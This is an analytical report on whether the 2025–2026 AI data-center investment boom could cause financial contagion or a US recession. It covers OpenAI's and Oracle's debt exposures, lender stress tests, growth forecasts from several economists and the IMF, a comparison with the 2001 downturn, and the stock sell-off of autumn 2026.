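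Wood's two arguments also have different implications for long-run inflation expectations. If investors mainly feared inflation, they would expect prices to rise faster many years from now. In June, however, Jefferies described the Fed's five-year forward measure of inflation expectations as "well anchored". That leaves expected Fed rate increases in the next few years, scarcer savings or compensation for risk to explain high long-term yields. This fits Wood's argument about savings better than his argument about inflation, but it fits large federal deficits equally well. The June reading also came before most of the autumn rise in yields.

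Higher yields can slow AI investment itself. The Fed raises rates to reduce spending, and higher borrowing costs hurt Oracle and smaller data center companies long before they hurt Amazon or Alphabet.

### How trouble could spread between borrowers

The usual example of contagion is OpenAI's contract with Oracle. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years from 2027, or about $60 billion a year. Its revenue was running at around $40 billion a year in August, which would cover only two-thirds of the payments even if it had no other costs. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have expensive data centers and less income to service its debt.

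Oracle's problems could spread to others. One more cut to its credit rating would take its bonds below investment grade, and many funds can hold only investment-grade debt. Oracle is becoming the largest nonfinancial borrower in the main index of investment-grade bonds, according to Patterson and Mallaby, so it has many lenders. Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert Financial told The Straits Times that a missed payment could "trigger contagion" across AI finance.

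Guarantees can also spread losses. Broadcom's guarantee in the Anthropic deal is valuable as long as Broadcom is financially strong, but Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips. Hepp points out that the guarantee is therefore weakest when lenders would need it. Bond insurers had the same problem before 2008 because they guaranteed securities that all failed at the same time.

Nvidia has a similar link to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032. Central banks call this circular financing, because one company acts as supplier, investor and customer. The ECB warns that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

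Lenders that accept chips as collateral depend on the chips' resale value. CoreWeave obtained an $8.5 billion credit agreement from a group of banks, and critics objected that it was borrowing for five years to buy chips that might become obsolete sooner. Mallaby replied that used chips have been worth about half their original price after three years. Suppose a company borrows $80 against $100 of chips and repays it evenly over five years. After three years it owes $32, and chips worth $50 still cover the loan. If the chips are worth only $25, because a better model has appeared or several laboratories are selling at once, the lender would lose $7 in a default.

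One reason for less concern about the borrowing is that most of these companies had little debt. Patterson and Mallaby note that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon still owed less relative to their earnings than a typical company in the S&P 500. CoreWeave also signs up a customer before it buys chips, so the customer has to keep paying even if demand falls. Amazon or Google could afford to do that, but an AI laboratory might not.

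Slok also argues that lenders are less vulnerable than in 2008. Some investment banks then had more than 30 times as much debt or assets as capital, while he puts banks at around 10 today. Business development companies, the listed and private funds that lend to many data center projects, cannot by law exceed a ratio of two. Insurers owe their customers money over decades, so they don't face a run the way a bank can. These differences from 2008 are real, though Slok works for a large lender to AI projects and has an interest in giving a reassuring answer.

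The Fed's findings are less reassuring. Leverage at large life insurers and hedge funds was at or near record levels, and business development companies were limiting how much money investors could withdraw. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that is ordinary lending to sound companies, but Barr warned that when investors can't see who holds the risk, they may sell everything that looks similar.

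Hepp ran a stress test of a severe fall in confidence. AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion, but lenders lost only $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6% to 13% of the debt he had mapped. Private credit funds would take the first losses, which would pass to the pension funds and university endowments that invest in them. Banks would lose less because borrowers usually have to repay them first.

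The estimate depends on which companies keep paying their debts. Hepp assumes that strong hyperscalers would face wider spreads but not default, and he calls the share price loss an illustration, not a forecast. He estimates that lenders would lose much less than shareholders, and he expects funds to recognize their losses gradually, through failed refinancings and lower valuations. AI investment could fall much faster, because a developer who can't refinance stops ordering equipment long before lenders have recorded their losses.

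## What forecasts and the 2001 downturn say about a fall in AI investment

Most economists who have estimated the effect of a fall in AI investment expect it to slow US growth by a quarter to three-quarters of a percentage point in a year, which would not be enough to cause a recession. Citi and Oxford Economics are more worried. The outcome probably depends more on how far share prices fall and whether companies outside AI also lose access to credit than on the drop in data center spending.

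### Growth depends on the change in spending

AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so the economy can slow even if companies never cut their spending. The table starts with AI investment at 2.5% of GDP, Furman's figure for data centers and their equipment in late 2026. The last column assumes that imports supply three-quarters of that investment.

| Change in AI investment over a year | Gross contribution to growth (percentage points) | Contribution after imports |
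|---|---|---|
| 40% rise | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| 20% fall | −0.5 | −0.125 |

If AI investment grows by 40% one year and stays level the next, its gross contribution to economic growth drops by one percentage point. If spending instead falls by 20%, the contribution drops by only another half a point. Most of the slowdown can therefore happen without any cut in spending.

A later fall would also reduce growth more. After one more year of 40% growth, AI investment would be about 3.4% of GDP. A 20% fall would then subtract 0.7 points from GDP growth before accounting for imports, or about 0.17 points after accounting for them.

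Current spending plans imply a smaller boost to growth in 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that a handful of hyperscalers will spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and $1 trillion or more in 2027. If they spend exactly $1 trillion, the yearly increase will shrink from about $400 billion (1.2% of GDP) in 2026 to $200 billion (0.6%) in 2027. These totals include data centers abroad and higher chip prices, so they overstate the contribution to US growth in both years.

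### Why Wood expects spending to fall

Wood doubts that AI companies will earn enough to justify what they are spending. In a May 2026 note titled "The mother of all capex cycles", he calculated that capital expenditure would use 92% of the largest technology companies' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023. ANI's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain* (2026) reports that he expected AI to be more like the airline industry, where companies must keep buying expensive equipment, than like internet businesses in which one company wins most of the customers. He saw the main risk as "a sudden realisation by hyperscalers, or investors, that they have over invested".

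As evidence, Wood cited press reports that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly users. ChatGPT's share of web traffic had also fallen from 77.4% to 56.7%, while Google Gemini's had risen from 6% to 25.5%. These figures are better evidence of strong competition than of weak demand, because many users had apparently moved to another AI product.

Wood's October report focused on who will pay for the data centers. At the end of June, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle had a combined backlog of $2.34 trillion in signed contracts for services they had not yet delivered. *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* (龙, 2026) reports that the backlog had nearly tripled in a year and that OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of it. Wood described this as unsecured lending to two unprofitable companies and compared it to the housing credit that collapsed in 2008.

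Half of the backlog is about $1.17 trillion. If the contracts ran for six years, the two laboratories would owe almost $200 billion a year. OpenAI was earning only about $40 billion a year, so the laboratories would need much more revenue or investor funding. A hyperscaler that lost these customers could rent the same capacity to others, but probably at a lower price if both laboratories were in trouble.

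The hyperscalers' reported profits also depend on the AI companies they supply. Over the year to mid-2026, the four largest hyperscalers' annual profits rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion. A category of income made up mainly of paper gains on stakes in private companies rose by $224 billion over the same period, which accounts for the entire increase. If investors lowered their valuations of the AI laboratories, the hyperscalers would have to report losses on their stakes just as their largest customers were finding it harder to raise money.

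The cash these companies have left after capital expenditure fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts expected it to fall to −$13 billion in the third quarter. Wood therefore questioned the consensus forecast that the four companies would increase their capital expenditure from $723 billion in 2026 to $993 billion in 2027.

He also expects American companies to lose customers to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* reported this warning in July, and Wood repeated it in October with new figures. The average price of a million tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) had fallen 52% since May, to $0.98. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the leading Chinese models processed 76 trillion tokens in one week of late September,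 compared with 14 trillion for the leading American models.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lower prices also don't have to reduce revenue. After a 52% price cut, revenue stays the same if token use slightly more than doubles, and use of Chinese models on OpenRouter had doubled in ten weeks. Data centers could stay busy even if American laboratories made little money, though the laboratories would then struggle to pay for the capacity they have ordered.

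Wood has not said when the spending will fall. In May he put major technology companies' capital expenditure for 2027 at $800 billion, and by October the consensus forecast for just four of them was almost $200 billion higher. His evidence on cash flow grew stronger over those months, but the companies had not cut their spending plans.

### Why others expect demand to hold up

Companies that rent out AI chips say they can't meet demand. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $3.66 billion, and its chief executive said it was "largely sold out through 2027". *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) also reports that prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chip capacity and had renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices.

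Customers are now paying higher prices for old chips, which weakens the argument that AI equipment becomes nearly worthless before its owners can repay their loans. But the higher prices do not resolve Wood's objection about who the customers are. If AI laboratories pay with investors' money, a full data center can still depend on investors' confidence. OpenAI's $300 billion contract alone would make up about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog.

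AI investment could also stay large but stop growing. Thoelcke quotes the investor Stephanie Link, who said in November that spending on data centers through 2030 might be $3–4 trillion instead of $7 trillion, and called that "still a lot of money". Spread over the four years from 2027 to 2030, that would average $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, close to what the hyperscalers already spend. Suppliers could do well at that level, but the spending would add little to GDP growth.

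In a conversation published by Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, Furman said that AI companies seem unable to keep customers from switching to a competitor, and that older models are good enough for most people. This makes it hard to see where large profits would come from. But he recalled calling Tesla's shares a bubble in 2017, before they rose about 2,000%. He thinks even a small chance that Anthropic will dominate the economy could justify its valuation.

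Jared Bernstein, who took part in the same conversation, called AI "probably a bubble" because planned spending far exceeds the earnings he considers plausible. He has become more worried since late 2025, when the companies were still paying for most of the spending out of their own cash flow. He expects AI to raise productivity even if investors lose money. None of the three claimed to know when a fall might come.

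### What the forecasts assume

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate what would happen if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, but the result would be "nothing resembling a recession". The total loss of about three-quarters of a point is slightly larger than the 0.6% that he thinks the boom had added to GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The forecast has the same weaknesses as his estimate of the boom, particularly the model's simple treatment of banks and credit.

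Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, expects a more gradual change, with AI investment growing more slowly in 2027 and falling by about 10% in 2028. Ma reports her calculation that yearly revenue from outside customers would have to increase tenfold by 2030 to justify current plans. That would require growth of almost 80% a year for four years. Redwood thinks this is possible, but only if AI displaces existing businesses and workers much faster than it has so far.

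She estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, so a slowdown would remove about that much. A 10% fall in investment might then lower GDP by 0.1%. The import shares imply a similar figure, since 10% of a category worth 2.5–3.4% of GDP is about 0.3%, and a quarter of that is a little under 0.1%. She expects lower share prices to have a larger effect. The previous year's rise in the stock market had added about 0.4% to GDP, and she thinks a fall in the market would subtract a similar amount.

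EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives two further reasons for the firm's confidence. Data centers take years to build, so developers would probably finish current projects even if they planned fewer new ones. Technology companies have also hired relatively few people during the boom, so they would have fewer workers to lay off. The first reason depends on demand for AI services staying strong, because a developer with no tenant and no lender has little reason to finish a building.

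Economist Ernie Tedeschi expects a smaller effect. He estimates that slower AI investment would reduce US growth from 2% to 1.5–1.75%, according to Traders Union's *AI-related capital spending slowdown could weigh on GDP, Ernie Tedeschi notes*. His estimate covers a slowdown in capital spending but not necessarily a stock market crash. Morningstar estimated that AI investment added 0.4–0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2025, which suggests a loss similar to or slightly larger than Tedeschi's estimate if spending stopped rising.

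In a 2025 Oxford Economics scenario, investment and share prices fell together and US growth dropped to 0.8% in 2026, which the firm's lead economist, Adam Slater, called "flirting with recession". He thought a fall of around 25% in technology shares was a reasonable benchmark, according to *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows* (2025). At about the same time, Oxford projected 2.3% growth for 2026 if technology investment stayed constant as a share of GDP, so the downturn would lower growth by roughly 1.5 points, about three times Furman's first-year effect. Slater wrote that GDP would have "barely grown" in early 2025 without technology investment. That is true only before subtracting imports, and it is unclear how much of the imported equipment his model accounts for.

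Citi warned in July 2026 that a decline in AI investment could cause a mild recession. Ma reports that this was partly because rising share prices had encouraged households to spend more of their income, and the saving rate had become historically low. After-tax income is a little over 70% of GDP, so if households saved one percentage point more of it, their spending would fall by about 0.7% of GDP. That would matter more than losing all the American production that comes from a year's growth in data center spending.

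The April edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario in which credit tightens, total US investment falls 3% below the forecast and share prices fall 20%. Companies pay 0.75 percentage points more to borrow, and investors demand higher yields on long-term government bonds. The loss is about 1.2% of world output over two years, according to Yicai's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026).

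The IMF assumed a smaller fall in investment than Furman did. Total investment is about a fifth of GDP, so the IMF's 3% decline is roughly 0.6% of GDP, while Furman removed extra spending worth 1.3% of GDP. But the IMF found a larger effect on the whole world than Furman found on the United States, even though the IMF's scenario concentrates the shock there. Although the two models differ in many ways, much of the gap probably comes from credit.

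In October the IMF published another scenario in which an AI bust lowers world growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) describes falling US investment, weaker Asian exports, a stock market crash and a weaker dollar in this scenario. The IMF said this was not a forecast and did not call it more likely than its two alternatives. In one, AI raises productivity while inflation stays under control. In the other, suppliers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the productivity gains arrive.

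| Forecast | Assumed change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tedeschi, in Traders Union | Slower AI investment | US growth of 1.5–1.75% instead of 2% |
| Furman | Data center boom ends and AI share gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 points lower in the second |
| Capital Economics, in Ma | AI investment slows, then falls 10%; share prices fall | 0.3 points from slower investment, 0.1 from the later fall and about 0.4 from share prices |
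| Oxford Economics | Technology investment slows and share prices fall | US growth of 0.8% |
| Citi, in Ma | AI investment falls; lower share prices would add to the damage | Possible mild US recession |
| IMF, April | US investment falls 3%, US shares fall 20%, borrowing costs rise | World output about 1.2% lower over two years |
| IMF, October, in 凤凰网 | AI bust with a stock market crash | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |

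Some Asian economies would suffer much more than the United States because they make the equipment. Redwood estimates that slower AI investment would reduce growth in 2027 by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan and 1 point in South Korea. AMRO, a research organization that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, calculated that the region's growth could slow to 2.5% in 2027 if global AI investment grew only as fast as it did in 2024. Apart from the pandemic, that would be the region's weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

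### What would turn a slowdown into a recession

The IMF treats annual growth below 1% as consistent with a mild US recession like that of 2001. By that standard, Oxford's 0.8% would probably count as a recession, while the results from Furman, Tedeschi and Capital Economics would not. The next table adds up separate shocks to show how growth could fall that far. It starts with the IMF's 2.3% forecast for 2027, reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

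| Change | Effect (percentage points) | Resulting US growth |
|---|---|---|
| IMF forecast | | 2.3% |
| AI investment stops rising | −0.3 | 2.0% |
| Share prices fall as Redwood expects | −0.4 | 1.6% |
| Other business investment falls 10% | −0.6 | 1.0% |

The last step assumes that other business investment is about 11.5% of GDP and that half of it is spent on American products. Without that step, growth stays well above 1%. The table is only an illustration and probably counts part of the first step twice, because the IMF already assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. It also leaves out later rounds of lost income and any help from lower interest rates.

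A recession would therefore probably require trouble outside AI. Lenders might charge all companies higher interest after losing money on data centers, or companies in other industries might postpone projects because their customers were spending less. Bivens says that fragile financing could amplify a fall in AI spending, but that this effect is much harder to assess than the direct loss of investment or the wealth effect.

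If companies reduced AI investment over three years, electricians and builders would have time to find other work, and lower interest rates could revive home building. A sudden stop would leave more people unemployed before other industries had expanded. Redwood expects a gradual decline because hyperscalers must replace old equipment and still want to stay ahead of competitors.

The Federal Reserve's response is less certain than usual. In Furman's model, the Fed lowers interest rates when demand weakens, which offsets part of the loss. But in late November 2026, investors were almost certain that the Fed would raise rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). A fall in AI spending would reduce inflationary pressure, and the Fed could then cut rates instead. But if high energy prices kept inflation up, it might cut later or by less than the model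 assumes.

How weak growth would become also depends on how fast the economy is growing when AI investment falls. A loss of 0.7 percentage points leaves growth at 1.6% if it would otherwise have been 2.3%, but at only 0.5% if it would have been 1.2%. The strong third quarter of 2026 therefore gives the United States some protection against an early fall, but is weak evidence about conditions in 2028.

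### What happened in 2001

The last comparable technology boom ended in 2000. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and other businesses had bought computers and software at record rates. Business investment peaked around the end of that year, and a recession followed from March to November 2001.

The table uses rounded annual data from BEA and covers all business investment because the technology slump spread well beyond telecommunications. The contribution is an estimate that treats business investment as 14% of GDP and does not subtract imports.

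| Year | GDP growth | Growth of business investment | Gross contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.1% | 9% | +1.3 |
| 2001 | 1.0% | −2% | −0.3 |
| 2002 | 1.7% | −7% | −1.0 |

Business investment fell by only about 2% in 2001, but its contribution to growth dropped by 1.6 percentage points because it had grown so fast the year before. That drop accounted for about half of the slowdown in GDP growth. In 2002 investment fell much further, yet GDP grew faster. Consumers kept spending, and home building held up as interest rates fell.

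This pattern supports Redwood's view that a fall in capital spending alone has generally not been enough to cause a recession. But waiting for a large fall in AI investment could be a mistake, since the 2001 recession came when investment stopped growing. Other shocks also contributed to that recession. Companies were selling from inventory instead of ordering new goods, and the September 11 attacks disrupted travel and business. The turn in investment could therefore directly explain at most the 1.6 points, and imports of equipment would lower that figure.

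The largest debt failures came after the recession had ended. Global Crossing, which had built an international fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, a telephone company that had inflated its profits through accounting fraud, followed in July with about $41 billion. These failures ruined many investors but did not cause a banking crisis like that of 2008. WorldCom's debt was almost 0.4% of US GDP, about the same share of the economy as the upper end of Hepp's estimate of lenders' total losses in an AI crash.

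Furman finds that spending on data centers and their equipment has already exceeded the telecom and fiber buildout as a share of GDP, so a downturn could cut more spending this time. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that spending in the current boom will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would also exceed the earlier railroad and highway booms.

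However, the United States makes a smaller share of the equipment than it did during the dot-com boom, according to Neil Shearing of Capital Economics. If AI investment's contribution to GDP growth fell from 1.3 percentage points to -0.3, as business investment's did in 2001, the direct loss would be 1.6 points, but only 0.4 if imports supplied three-quarters of the investment. The larger role of imports is the best reason to expect a smaller effect on GDP than in 2001.

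American households are more exposed to share prices than they were in 2000. Slater put their direct and indirect shareholdings at about 250% of yearly disposable income, up from 180% in 2000. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002, which on the 2000 holdings meant a loss of about 90% of a year's disposable income. A fall of about 36% would now cause the same loss relative to income. Slater thought a smaller fall was likely, because share prices were less stretched in 2025 than in 2000.

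The government also had more room to respond in 2001. The Fed cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year, and Congress could cut taxes after several years of budget surpluses. In 2026 the Fed was raising rates, and the federal deficit was close to $2 trillion. But most of the largest AI spenders have profitable older businesses, which many telecom companies lacked.

Krugman draws a different lesson from the period, which is that the use of AI could grow strongly while its investors lose heavily. The internet became as important as its supporters had hoped, but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. Fiber laid in 2000 could carry traffic for decades, while AI chips need replacing within a few years. If today's investors lose money, they will therefore leave less equipment that later users can still use.

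### The share price falls of autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall after the S&P 500 reached a record on October 6, 2026. At the end of October, five technology companies disclosed plans to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that their plans had unsettled investors and contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100. Investors worried that the companies were spending too much, but the companies planned to spend more in response to strong demand.

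A larger fall came on November 5, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites worries about financing and returns. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new US data center capacity expected in 2028. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave rose to a record.

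CoreWeave's shares then rose about 31% in a week after it reported strong results. But on November 20 the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%, leaving it more than 10% below its October record. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, to below its level at the start of the year. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, and were more than 40% below their October peak.

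Prices recovered somewhat over the next two weeks. The Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,187 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), about 7% above its close on November 20. AI shareholders still had large losses. If households lost 10% of their share wealth and prices did not recover, their spending could eventually fall by about 0.4% of GDP, but mostly in 2027 and 2028.

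The falls have shown that investors can change their minds quickly and that weaker AI companies would then pay more to borrow. They do not yet show whether the economy can cope if AI investment stops growing. BEA will not publish its first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP until early 2027, and much of the equipment installed in that quarter was ordered months before share prices fell. The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index rose from 48 in October to 51.5 in November, but people can report feeling better and still spend less.

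The bond market has so far behaved differently from the IMF's scenario, in which investors also demand higher yields on government debt. On November 20, investors bought Treasuries for safety, and the 10-year yield briefly fell from 5.05% to 4.91%. If a longer fall in AI shares also lowered yields, cheaper mortgages would help home building and offset part of the loss. One day's trading is weak evidence that this would happen, particularly with the 30-year yield still around 5.36%.

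AI companies could still raise money during the sell-off. Anthropic went public on November 19, the day before the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, in a base offering worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On December 7, CoreWeave announced another $3 billion investment from the trading firm Jane Street, as CFi.CN reported. Such deals help AI companies pay for the capacity they have promised to buy or build, but also show how much they depend on outside money.

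Analysts have started to lower their forecasts. Apollo's chief economist, Slok, said in early December that growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending might have peaked. A few days later, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of capital spending by specialized AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion through 2030, citing expensive credit, slow permits and construction delays. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (Yam News, 2026) reports much smaller cuts for the hyperscalers, 11% for Microsoft's data center spending and 2% for Amazon's.

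Analysts changed these forecasts, but companies have not necessarily changed their plans. Even after the cuts, Bloomberg Intelligence expects combined capital expenditure by hyperscalers and specialized cloud companies to grow about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. If US AI investment started at 2.5% of GDP and grew at those rates, its contribution to GDP growth before subtracting imports would fall from 1.0 percentage point in 2027 to about 0.3 points in 2028. After subtracting imports, the contribution would fall from 0.25 points to less than 0.1, even though spending would be higher than ever.
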